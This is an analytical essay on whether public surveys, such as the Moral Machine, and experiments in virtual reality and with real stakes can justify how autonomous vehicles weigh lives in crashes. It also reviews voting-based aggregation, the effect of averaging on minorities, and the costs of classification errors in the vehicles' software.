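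Using language models to answer in place of the missing people may distort the results. Kim and colleagues told three models to answer as, for example, a man or a woman, or a conservative or a progressive person. The models exaggerated the differences between groups, especially political ones. GPT-4o, which generally came closest to human answers, reversed its preference for people of higher status when it answered as a progressive, but human progressives showed no such reversal. Newer models may do better, but researchers would still need answers from the missing groups to check them.

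### The same dilemmas with other participants

Some of the Moral Machine's results recur among people who did not seek out the website, which is the best reason to trust those results. In Bigman and Gray's roughly representative British and American samples, participants who had to choose one group over another favored the same groups as the Moral Machine's users on age, gender and number.

Agrawal and colleagues repeated some of the dilemmas with 2,086 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who received 50 cents for judging 28 of them. Five of the dilemmas were attention checks that offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone. The researchers excluded anyone who more than once chose to kill everyone. The table gives the share who saved a person instead of a dog when the car was heading for the person.

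| Person | Crossing | Moral Machine | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | legally | 81% | 89% |
| Man | illegally | 66% | 81% |
| Homeless person | legally | 79% | 88% |
| Homeless person | illegally | 61% | 79% |
| Criminal | legally | 50% | 65% |
| Criminal | illegally | 37% | 63% |

In both samples, people were less likely to save criminals, and less likely to save anyone who was crossing illegally. But the paid participants were more willing to save the person in every case, and illegal crossing mattered less to them. It lowered a man's chance of being saved by eight percentage points on Mechanical Turk, compared with 15 in the Moral Machine. When a criminal was crossing illegally, most paid participants chose to save them and most Moral Machine users did not, a gap of 26 points. Chance cannot explain this gap, since the margin of error with 326 paid participants per dilemma is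 about five points. Careless clicking on the Moral Machine website cannot explain it either, because that would have pulled the website's result toward 50%, not below it.

Differences in who took part may not fully explain the gap. The paid participants also judged more dilemmas, had to pass attention checks and had less reason to treat the task as a game. Giving the paid version to a random half of the website's visitors would have separated the effects of these conditions from the effect of the sample.

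Moral Machine users were more likely to spare a child crossing illegally, instead of an elderly person, if the child was alone than if each side also included an adult. For boys in the car's path, the shares were 64% and 52%. Agrawal and colleagues write that the paid participants also made more allowance for children on their own, but their table shows the opposite, with 64% for a boy alone and 71% with the adults. The column headings may be swapped. Their statistical test would not reveal such a mistake, because it checks only whether two percentages differ, not which is larger.

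These repetitions support the claim that most people, if they have to choose, will save humans before pets, larger groups before smaller ones and the young before the old. They give much less support to exact percentages or to weak preferences, such as staying on course. They also cannot reveal a fault in the question, such as the lack of a third option.

Researchers could put the same dilemmas to a probability sample of about 1,000 people in one country. The margin of error would be roughly three percentage points, plus any error from people declining to take part. By comparing the answers with those of the Moral Machine's users from that country, researchers could estimate the correlation in Meng's identity. They would then know which of the website's results to correct, and by how much, at least for that country.

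## Stated judgments compared with behaviour

Even a perfect survey of a representative sample would record only what people say. Whether they would act the same way matters to a car company that wants to know who will ride in its cars, and may matter for deciding what the cars should do.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, reports six online studies run in 2015 with 1,928 Americans, who were recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% of 451 participants approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. The other four studies also asked about buying such cars or requiring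 them by law.

| Study | Participants | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, imagining a relative on board? (1 to 100) | 50 if it protects its passengers, 19 if it minimizes deaths |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points does a car that kills its passenger to save ten people deserve? | 50 for morality, 50 as other people's car, 33 as one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? (0 to 100) | average below 50 in every version |
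| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy the car? | 59 without regulation, 21 with it |

The figures for studies 3, 4 and 6 are medians. Participants were also more inclined to buy the protective car when they imagined a relative on board, according to Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper. Bonnefon and his co-authors describe the gap between approving of self-sacrificing cars and wanting to buy one as a social dilemma.

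The conflict is between two stated answers, one about what is moral and one about what people would buy, since nobody in these studies bought a car or turned one down. The two answers may not contradict each other, because a person can think it admirable to donate a kidney to a stranger without intending to do it. The purchase questions also came right after a vivid story about the buyer's own death. In a showroom, the same person would be thinking about price and comfort, and might never consider this kind of crash.

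The researchers worry that a law requiring the sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off a safer technology. An effect on buyers much smaller than the drop from 59 to 21 would be enough. Waymo's cars, for example, have had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had nearly sixty. A rule about sacrificing passengers could have improved the outcome of those three at most, but if it had left 10% of the miles to human drivers, there would have been about five more serious crashes. Only people's behaviour can show whether a law would put off that many of them, or any at all.

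### Driving in virtual reality

Researchers at Osnabrück University in Germany observed how people steer instead of asking them what a car should do. For *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car heading for two obstacles, one in each lane. The obstacles were objects, animals or people. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not brake, and they had either one or four seconds to decide.

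To describe the choices, the researchers gave each obstacle a value v. Apart from a small effect of the lane the car started in, the probability that people spare obstacle A instead of B is then

P(A spared) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)).

When people had four seconds to decide, the model's value for a boy was 2.76 and for a man 2.12, so it predicts that people spare the boy about 65% of the time. It correctly predicted 92% of the four-second choices and 81% of the one-second choices. However, a simpler model with one value for each broad category, such as animals or single humans, did about as well, so the experiment did not establish that age matters. It had little chance of doing so, because the 909 choices at each time limit covered 153 pairs of obstacles, or about six choices per pair.

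In some trials one lane was empty, and anyone who hit the obstacle in the other lane had presumably made a mistake. This happened in 2.8% of those trials when people had four seconds to choose and 12% when they had one. If the mistakes came from pressing keys at random, about 24% of the one-second choices were random, since half of random choices would be right by chance. A preference that people otherwise act on 90% of the time would then appear in only about 80% of choices. The less consistent choices at one second could therefore come mostly from key-press mistakes, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether people's moral decisions also became less clear-cut.

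In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues gave 189 people, aged 24 on average, four seconds to make each choice. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six adults stood in the other, 94% to 96% of participants hit the one adult. Most also spared younger people over older ones. Most would drive onto a sidewalk and hit one person there to save two or more on the street.

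In the last part of the experiment, participants could avoid a group of two to seven people only by driving off a cliff. About half were consistently willing to do this for even the smallest gain in lives, and in the best-fitting model, participants generally switched to self-sacrifice when the group reached five people. They seemed much more willing to sacrifice themselves than the Americans' purchase intentions suggested, but driving off a virtual cliff is no more dangerous than clicking an answer. Some participants had also driven into the group to stop the car, and said afterwards that it was too slow to kill anyone.

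Doubts about the scenario were justified, because a real driver could have stopped in time. The car moved at 36 km/h, and people came into view about 55 metres ahead. The Wuppertal team assumed a braking distance of only 46.5 metres even at 50 km/h. Of the 216 participants, 15 did not finish because they felt sick or objected to the experiment, so the results leave out some of the people who least wanted to make such choices.

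Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) directly compared virtual reality with a questionnaire in *How does the method change what we measure?*. They randomly assigned 85 people to either a headset with about four seconds per choice or an ordinary monitor with no time limit. Everyone judged both realistic scenes and plain text versions. Another 93 people used only the headset, with either about four seconds or less than two per choice. Across all these conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women about 60%.

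In the second experiment, however, participants spared elderly people more often in the realistic scenes than in the text, perhaps because the virtual figures looked younger than the word "elderly" suggests. Severe time pressure weakened age-based preferences. The comparison between headset and monitor was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the display on how much age influenced choices. Still, the answers were similar enough that a researcher studying simple choices like these could save the cost of headsets.

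The gap is much larger in other dilemmas. In one, the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which about 10% of people said in writing that they would push, but up to 70% did so in virtual reality. Steering a car away from one group and toward another doesn't involve physically attacking someone, which may be why written and virtual-reality responses differ less in crash dilemmas.

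The headset and questionnaire results agree, but both methods forced participants to choose a victim, so they may not measure what people want from a car. Paulo and colleagues surveyed people about impartial options as part of a newer German project, EMERGENCY-VRD, but used written scenarios. Researchers could give drivers in a headset the same options, such as a button that leaves the choice to chance, and see whether they still want to ignore age when a child is standing in front of them.

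### Choices that seemed real

For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought students in Ghent, Belgium, into a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

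Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of the 83 others who only read about the situation said they would not. People were therefore more willing to harm one to spare five when the choice seemed real. But the paper does not describe assigning students to the two groups at random. The students in the room were also, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would follow. Only 12 were completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results. For many of the others, though, the choice was still partly hypothetical.

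Before the experiment, the students had rated how appropriate it would be to harm a few people to save more in ten written dilemmas. These ratings predicted the hypothetical choice about the mice, but their relationship with the real choice was not statistically significant. Bostyn and his co-authors overstated this result when they concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behavior. A rating one point higher on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and 1.35 in the real one, but the published figures imply a margin of error for the real version from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalyzed the data and found no significant difference between the two predictions, and Bostyn (2019) concedes that the study could not settle this point.

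The timing may also have made the dilemmas look better at predicting the hypothetical choice. Students given that choice read about the mice directly after answering the ten dilemmas, when it was easy to stay consistent with their answers. The others entered the room one or two weeks later.

It is also uncertain whether real consequences generally make people more willing to harm one person to help several. Colman (2019) cites an earlier experiment that found the opposite. Participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by having one other child lose a meal instead. When the meals were real, 80% of British participants and 49% of Chinese participants did so.

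Bostyn's group later used people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants had to decide whether a real, painful electric shock would go to two volunteers, who were working with the researchers, or to a third instead. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, although Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". The volunteers' gender made no significant difference, which fits the finding that most people want cars to ignore gender.

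Each participant then watched the shocks and made the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. This is possible even though two-thirds of people repeated their choice, because if 80% shock the single person each time and the two decisions are unrelated, 32% will switch. The wish to take turns does not carry over easily to cars. The same people were at risk both times in the experiment, but each car crash involves new victims, so a car that alternated between hitting children and hitting old people would spare nobody a second injury.

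Answers to hypothetical dilemmas can predict behaviour years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them scenarios in which the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses. People who had consistently minimized deaths in their earlier answers were more likely to minimize losses, and most participants minimized losses in every scenario that had bonuses on both tracks. However, a dollar is a small stake, and the data did not show the links with personality that Dickinson had expected from the earlier answers.

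In all these experiments, the person deciding was safe. The conflict in the 2015 surveys arose when people's decisions could get them killed, and other research suggests that people overestimate their generosity when they have something to lose. FeldmanHall and colleagues, in *What we say and what we do* (2012), compared real and hypothetical choices in which people could keep money by letting someone else receive an electric shock. According to Colman, participants said they would give up more money to prevent mild shocks than they did when the shocks were real. If car buyers are similar, the half of participants who drove off the virtual cliff are a poor guide to how many people would accept a car that might sacrifice them.

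### Passengers in driverless taxis

People who ride in driverless taxis do have something to lose. Their bookings could show how much longer they will wait, or how much more they will pay, for a car without a driver, and whether they stop booking after a crash is reported. Such data would be better evidence about trust than questionnaires.

Bookings of driverless taxis would reveal little about whom passengers think a car should spare. Passengers choose between a driverless taxi and a bus or a human driver, not between two driverless taxis, one of which would sacrifice them. Someone who hates the idea of a taxi that would sacrifice her might still book it because she has never heard of the rule or thinks such a crash too unlikely to worry about. To test whether knowing the rule affects demand, a company could announce it in some cities before others and compare bookings. If they hardly changed,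 the fear that such a rule would keep people away from automated vehicles would look exaggerated, at least for taxis. People may care more about the programming of a car they own and put their children in.

Bookings also leave out everyone outside the car. A cyclist who dislikes how closely the taxis pass cannot show it by booking a different taxi. A company that learned only from its passengers' behaviour would therefore tend to favour passengers.

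### Reflexes and considered judgments

In a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) argues that drivers' decisions in virtual reality are the wrong thing to measure, because nobody can make an informed moral judgment under the pressure of a crash. The people who design a car's software are not under that pressure, so he expects better decisions from them. He would have them start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism, rather than from snap decisions.

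Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues replied in *Response* (2018) that people's choices were highly consistent when they had four seconds to decide, and similar in kind when they had only one. They also point out that moral theories conflict with each other and can have odd results. Under utilitarianism, for example, a car might have to hit a cyclist who is wearing a helmet instead of one who is not. They think observed choices can supply initial numbers where a rule gives only a direction, and can show where a theory conflicts with what people find acceptable, but they do not want cars to copy drivers.

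Their point about consistency is weak, because reflexes, such as blinking at a puff of air, are also consistent across almost everyone. In their original paper, they themselves took the one-second results as a sign that people are poorly equipped to make quick moral decisions, and as a reason to prefer algorithms in such situations.

But Keeling's objection also applies to many surveys. In the 2019 comparison, people on the ordinary monitor had no time limit, yet they gave between 72% and 82% of their answers within the time allowed in the headset. Users of the Moral Machine could also click through its pictures in seconds. People without a time limit do not necessarily reflect, so the lack of a clear difference between limited and unlimited time is little evidence of what they would think if they did. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which people had to either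 answer within eight seconds or deliberate for three minutes first. In the most difficult dilemmas, those under time pressure were less willing to sacrifice one person for several.

A considered judgment can also matter even if it doesn't predict behaviour. Many people who drive too fast would still want a school bus to keep to the speed limit, and a company that programmed the bus from their driving would be ignoring their better judgment. Bialek (2019) and his co-authors accept the result with the mice but deny that it makes hypothetical dilemmas useless. Behaviour is the better measure for forecasting how many people will ride in a car, but considered judgment is the better starting point for a rule that people could defend to each other.

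Acts are still useful for forming that judgment because they can reveal considerations that the survey left out. Some participants in the shock experiment chose to harm the pair because two people could at least comfort each other, a reason that a question about numbers would not suggest. Researchers could let people drive in virtual reality, show them the pattern in their choices, and ask a few days later whether a car should follow it. The sliders at the end of the Moral Machine were a crude version of this.

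## Whether public judgments can justify a design choice

Even if a survey had none of the faults described so far, with respondents who match the public, questions that measure what they should, and answers people have thought about, it would show only what the public thinks an automated vehicle should do. We would not yet have a reason to build one that way, because a fact about what people think does not by itself imply what anyone ought to do. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) call inferring what we ought to do from such facts alone the naturalistic fallacy. Their example is someone who observes that few people are honest and concludes that dishonesty is ethical.

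A moral premise can connect survey results to a design choice, but it has to be plausible. The premise "Machines ought to reflect what people value" would turn any survey result into an instruction. The three authors reject it because people regularly behave badly and some societies have accepted slavery. They give evidence about people a supporting role, which is to show whether an action meets a condition set by a moral principle.

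How strong the premise has to be depends on how someone wants to use the survey. The table lists four uses, from weakest to strongest.

| Use of the survey | What it assumes besides the result |
|---|---|
| Warning of public anger | It is worth knowing in advance how people will react |
| Informing officials | People should have some influence over risks that others impose on them |
| Evidence to weigh with moral theory | A widely shared moral judgment counts for something unless there is a reason to distrust it |
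| A rule to program into the car | The car should do what the public prefers |

### Warning companies and informing officials

Surveys can usefully warn of public reactions even if the public is wrong. For example, De Freitas and Cikara found outrage at cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, and a manufacturer would want to know about that outrage even if it seemed unreasonable. Public acceptance also matters morally, because people who avoid a safer car out of disgust at one of its rules will travel in a more dangerous one.

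That argument could also excuse giving in to prejudice. If passengers avoided taxis that braked as readily for homeless people as for anyone else, a company might say it could save more lives by changing the software. The company can learn from a survey that it has a problem, but not whether it should change the rule, explain it or accept the loss of customers.

Some faults of a survey are useful when a company wants to predict public anger about crashes. In the experiment by Meder and colleagues, support for swerving was half as high when people knew that the car had hit someone. People will judge real crashes in the same way, so the company should include this effect in its prediction.

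The case for informing officials about public judgments is that automated vehicles impose risk on people such as pedestrians, who never agreed to share the street with them and have no contract with their makers. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that a law can be legitimate without popular support if the public had a part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. But they think that while officials are still choosing between policies, matching public preferences is one reason in a policy's favour.

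One objection is that officials ought to know more and judge better than survey respondents. This is a good reason not to let a survey decide, but officials can read a survey and still decide for themselves.

A harder problem is that a survey counts everyone equally even though some people bear more of the risk. Suppose 80% of people mostly drive and 20% mostly walk, and that 70% of the drivers and 20% of the walkers would accept more danger to pedestrians in return for fewer needless stops. Overall, 60% are in favour, but 80% of the walkers, who would bear most of the danger, object. Officials would therefore need the two groups' answers separately, and preferably their reasons too. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, which uses health care as its case, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu similarly find that referendums often give coarse results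 that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences.

### Opinions as moral evidence

The third use treats public judgments as evidence of what is right. The philosopher John Harris rejects this use. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the work in the Moral Machine experiment "useless" and finding it "outrageous in the extreme" that individual preferences might decide who is condemned to death.

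History gives this view some support. Large majorities once believed that women should be subordinate to men and that heretics deserved punishment. In smaller trolley studies, many people have favoured their compatriots over foreigners, and some have discriminated by race, class or disability. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that it would be best to forget our judgments about particular cases altogether.

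Savulescu and his co-authors reply that any available replacement for those judgments would partly depend on them. Moral theories disagree even about the standard trolley case. Utilitarians would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, some other philosophers think this is wrong, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. An official could therefore pick whichever theory suited a decision already made. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who, like the public, can be swayed by how a question is worded. Ignoring everyone else would replace the tyranny of the majority with that of "the unusual few".

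This reply shows that philosophers' intuitions deserve no special weight, but not that anyone's intuitions are reliable. The three authors add that agreement between cultures gives a judgment further support. That depends on whether the cultures could have made the same mistake, as a great many did about women's status.

A majority may also want something that it has no right to impose. If people have a right not to be endangered because of their ethnicity, a survey showing 90% support for endangering them would not remove that right. The Moral Machine's designers avoided this result by not asking about ethnicity. Kim and colleagues point out that this was itself an ethical choice. They add that it made the data an inaccurate picture of the culture without making them ethically sound, since nobody had assessed whether the other preferences were ethically acceptable. The website did ask about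 gender and social status. Researchers who leave out questions on moral grounds are already applying a moral theory, and it would be better to do so openly.

### Sifting public views through moral theory

Savulescu and colleagues propose a collective version of reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. In the original method, a person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles and revises both until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, and the aim is a defensible policy rather than a complete moral theory.

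Researchers first screen the data by discarding answers that depend on irrelevant wording or a passing mood, checking that the respondents represent the public, and comparing what people say with what they do. The paper gives an example from medicine, where fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a Down syndrome diagnosis, but over 90% of those who receive one do so.

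The second step compares the remaining judgments with several moral theories. A judgment gains weight if many theories support it and is discarded if nearly all reject it, however popular it is. This step also answers the objection about rights, since no serious theory supports choosing whom to save by ethnicity. The comparison requires deliberation, first among citizens where feasible, and then among officials and experts, who are supposed to work with the public's intuitions and not their own.

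The paper tries the method on three preferences from the Moral Machine and a fourth, for saving people without disabilities, from other research. It uses three moral theories. On the Kantian view, human dignity forbids sacrificing some people for the good of others. Utilitarians maximize total well-being, and contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know which of those involved they would be.

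| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | against | for | for | strong claim to shape policy |
| Younger people | against | for | for, at least if the gap is large | perhaps, for large gaps |
| Women | against | against | against | reject |
| People without disabilities | against | depends on how disability affects well-being | perhaps, for very severe disability | needs more evidence |

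On numbers, they cite a study of intensive care in which 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives over one, and two wanted to toss a coin. When the choice was between patients who would live almost equally long if saved, to 40 or 41 for example, people tended to prefer the coin. They therefore suggest that only large differences in age should count.

The procedure is sensible, but the paper's screening of the Moral Machine was too lenient. The paper argues that the size of the dataset eases the worry about self-selection, but Meng's formula shows that it does not. It also says that the written and pictorial versions gave the same results, although Awad and colleagues found stronger preferences among people who had opened the text. Its check for framing covers only pictures and text, so it misses that respondents had no option to treat people equally.

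That omission affects one of the paper's main examples. When a survey lets people say that the car should ignore gender, about nine in ten do, so the public agrees with the moral theories. The paper instead presents the preference for saving women as a popular view that moral theory should overrule.

Age is a harder case for this method, which is meant to give public attitudes the most influence where reasonable theories disagree, as they do about age. The share of people who want the car to ignore age depends heavily on how the question is worded. Strict screening would discard these answers, leaving the method without public input where that input is supposed to matter most.

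The authors admit that they have no set method for cases in which moral theories disagree about a popular judgment. They suggest giving more weight to theories that capture the public's views, but this risks counting the same survey twice, once as a judgment and again as support for the theory that agrees with it.

The method is nevertheless spreading. Bauer (2026) posted a job notice for CREST-SG, a national research programme in Singapore named after collective reflective equilibrium. Savulescu is one of the programme's leaders, and it studies artificial intelligence among other subjects.

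### A car that follows the vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), several of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, made the strongest use of public judgments in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They built a program that chooses victims according to the public's preferences. They argue that since ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, a machine can use society's aggregated opinion instead, but only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

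They started with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, or about 14 each. They described each outcome x by 23 numbers, including how many of each of the 20 characters would die, whether these were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The program then estimated a list of weights β for every voter, one weight per number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, β·x. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

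P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%.

Suppose a voter has a weight of −1 for each death and a further −0.5 if the victim is a child. Killing two adults scores −2 and killing one child scores −1.5. The difference is 0.5, so the model gives a 69% probability that this voter would sacrifice the child. A second voter with weights twice as large would rank all outcomes in the same order but choose more consistently.

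Next, the researchers averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. In an emergency, the car would use the averaged weights to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that most common voting rules would select this same outcome if applied to the preferences that the averaged model implies, so nobody has to choose among those rules.

To check the averaging, the researchers compared the system's choice with a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of tests with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of tests with ten, so averaging rarely changed the choice. But both sides of the comparison rely on the same individual models, so the tests do not show that those models match the voters.

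The system may not have had enough answers from each person to learn their preferences accurately. In a simulation with ten features and five possible outcomes, it picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter. Moral Machine users each made about half as many comparisons, with more than twice as many features, and many different sets of weights would usually fit all of one person's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble each other.

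A model that adds up weights also can't reproduce some patterns of judgment. Moral Machine users were more likely to spare a boy who was crossing illegally if he was alone than if each side also had an adult. If the two adults are alike, they cancel out when the model subtracts one side's score from the other's, so it predicts that the same percentage of users will spare the boy in both cases.

Under the choice rule, if two groups differ only in gender and women have even a slightly better average weight, the car will save the women every time. It would do so even if the population leaned only 55 to 45 towards women when forced to choose. The researchers ask whether a car should consider gender and profession at all, but their system includes both.

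They concede that users may have been poorly informed or hasty, and expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average, but mistakes that many users share would remain. A related project, which used the same approach to allocate donated food in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem by carefully choosing a few dozen voters from among the donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The case for programming a vote is much stronger there than in a crash, because these voters knew the subject and would live with the results, and a bad decision meant that food went to a less suitable pantry.

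### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging mathematically. They imagine a population of two groups, each made up of people who think alike, and ask how often the averaged result matches the smaller group's preference when the two groups disagree.

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many victims there are and 30% care only about how young they are. With the number first and youth second, the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1), so the average is (0.7, 0.3). Drawn as arrows, the two groups' weights are at right angles, and the average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow. If differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, then

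share of disputes the minority wins = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority).

Here that is 23/90, or 26%, which is less than the minority's 30% share of the population. The same formula gives the figures below for other cases.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Won by a minority of 30% | Won by a minority of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 9% |
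| 90° | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |

Averaging gives a minority less influence the more it disagrees with everyone else, but in this model a majority vote on each crash would give it none.

The results get worse for the minority if people answer strategically. In the example, the majority could pretend to prefer saving the old and report weights of about (0.90, −0.43). Combined with the minority's honest (0, 1), these give an average of (0.63, 0), which ignores age. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. Whenever neither group can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and hold almost opposite views, at least one can always gain by changing its answer.

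Moral Machine users probably did nothing like this. They had no reason to think that their answers would affect how a car was programmed, and they chose between pictures instead of reporting weights. The incentive would appear once manufacturers announced that they would use the answers, and an organized group could act on it more easily than one user among a million.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Applying the preferences of one randomly chosen person also rewards honesty, and it gives a 30% minority its way 30% of the time. Economists have called this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen.

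Giving minority opinions proportional influence would still not protect minorities on the road. If 10% of voters wanted cars to save their own ethnic group first, they would get their way in a tenth of disputed crashes. Wheelchair users may be too few to win many disputes under any voting rule, so protecting them requires limits on what the vote can decide.

### Scoring language models against the survey

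Some researchers now use the Moral Machine to score language models, for example by measuring how far a model's AMCEs are from the human ones. Before this kind of test became common for language models, LaCroix (2022) criticized it in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* for using survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. A high score shows that a system agrees with the average respondent, not that it acts ethically.

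He also argues that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answers. Philosophers vary the details of a case to see which ones change people's reactions, and Foot used her trolley case to think about abortion. His claim goes too far, since a hard question can have a right answer, and few people would find it hard to choose between a child and a cat. But the main objection does not depend on it.

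Someone who believes there are no moral facts might reply that social acceptance is the only thing left to measure. LaCroix accepts that the Moral Machine data would then be the right tool, but says researchers often present measurements of opinion as measurements of ethics. He worries that a company could one day call its car ethical because it performs well on such a test.

The objection applies equally to language models if closeness to human answers is supposed to show good moral judgment, but not if the aim is to find out whether a model can imitate survey respondents or predict how the public will react.

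### The choice already in the software

Developers who consult no one about how to weigh classification errors still build a value judgment into the car, usually the equal-cost rule, which treats all such errors as equally bad. Chan and colleagues argued in 2019 that better technology will not remove the need for a decision rule, and that choosing one means weighing lives against other considerations in the long run.

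Some ethicists' refusal to weigh lives at all is hard to implement in software. A strict rule against mistaking a human for something else would give that mistake an infinite penalty and lower the probability threshold for "human" to zero. Because the networks in question give every category at least a tiny probability, the car would label the whole road as people and never move.

This argument proves that somebody has to choose, but not that the public should. A regulator could set the costs, or engineers could derive them from crash data. Doing better than the equal-cost rule is weak evidence that the public chose well. The costs from the Wuppertal survey led to fewer overlooked pedestrians than that rule, but the altruistic costs that Chan and his co-authors made up in 2019 also raised recall.

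How much worse it is for a car to overlook a person in an image than to stop needlessly depends partly on facts and partly on values. Suppose overlooking a person leads to a death once in 10,000 times, and a needless stop causes whiplash once in 100,000 times. If one death is as bad as 100 cases of whiplash, then overlooking a person is 10 × 100 = 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Engineers can estimate the two probabilities from tests and crash records, and the public has no special knowledge of them. How bad a death is compared with whiplash is a value judgment, on which ordinary people have as much standing as engineers.

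In the Wuppertal survey, people had to provide all of this at once by setting sliders. That helps explain how groups that rated overlooking a person as worse could end up with a rule that overlooked more people. The objection that respondents do not know the consequences of their answers is therefore strong against that survey, but weaker against one in which engineers supply the consequences and respondents only weigh them.

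### General rules and particular victims

The Wuppertal team distinguishes two things that need an ethical assessment. One is the table of confusion costs, which applies to everybody and has only probable consequences. The other is the table's effect in a specific scene, where a particular person is overlooked or a particular driver is hit from behind. Assessing the second resembles the trolley problem because it involves comparing identifiable victims.

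A survey question about the general rule does not ask anyone to rank people. When engineers set the braking threshold, they do not know who will step into the road, and a better threshold can lower the risk for many people without treating any of them as expendable. Germany's official guidelines, for example, forbid weighing victims against each other but leave room for programming that reduces the number of injuries. Prejudice is also much less likely to influence answers about how many needless stops are worth one detected pedestrian than answers about whether to save an executive or a homeless person.

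The two assessments cannot stay entirely separate, though, because anyone who judges a rule by its consequences has to look at the concrete scenes. The team also warns that a table that reduces harm overall may look wrong in individual cases.

A general rule can also predictably put some groups at greater risk than others. Suppose the software treats something as human only if it estimates at least a 1% probability that it is, and its estimate falls below that for one in 1,000 people on foot and one in 200 wheelchair users. The car then fails to recognize wheelchair users five times as often, even though nobody chose to endanger them. Once the engineers know this, keeping the rule is a decision about who bears the risk. They could not learn from a survey that asked only about "humans" whether the public accepts the difference in risk.

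### Letting users decide

Another way to avoid averaging people's preferences is to let each user choose their own settings. The philosopher Jason Millar defends this with a case called the tunnel problem. A child runs in front of a car that is about to enter a narrow tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares this choice to end-of-life decisions, for which doctors need the patient's informed consent. In his view, engineers should not make such a personal decision for the passenger, just as doctors should not make one for the patient.

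The analogy with medical consent works for a passenger who would rather die than kill a child, since that passenger is giving up their own life. It doesn't extend to a passenger who would rather kill the child, because the child has not consented, and one patient's consent never permits a doctor to kill another patient.

Savulescu and colleagues object that people would program their cars to save themselves and their families, citing the 2015 surveys in which Americans preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. The problem would be serious if people acted on those intentions. For example, if a selfish setting prevented one death among passengers but caused three among pedestrians, and everyone rode and walked equally often, each person would be safer choosing that setting whatever the others did, but everyone would be in more danger if they all chose it. Savulescu and colleagues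 conclude that governments should set the rules and may use incentives or even coercion if buyers resist.

User choice is easier to defend when the user bears most of the risk. A company could set a minimum level of caution towards people outside the car and let passengers choose more caution in exchange for a slower, jerkier ride. That choice would still affect others, because a car that brakes more often for shadows also endangers the people in the car behind it.

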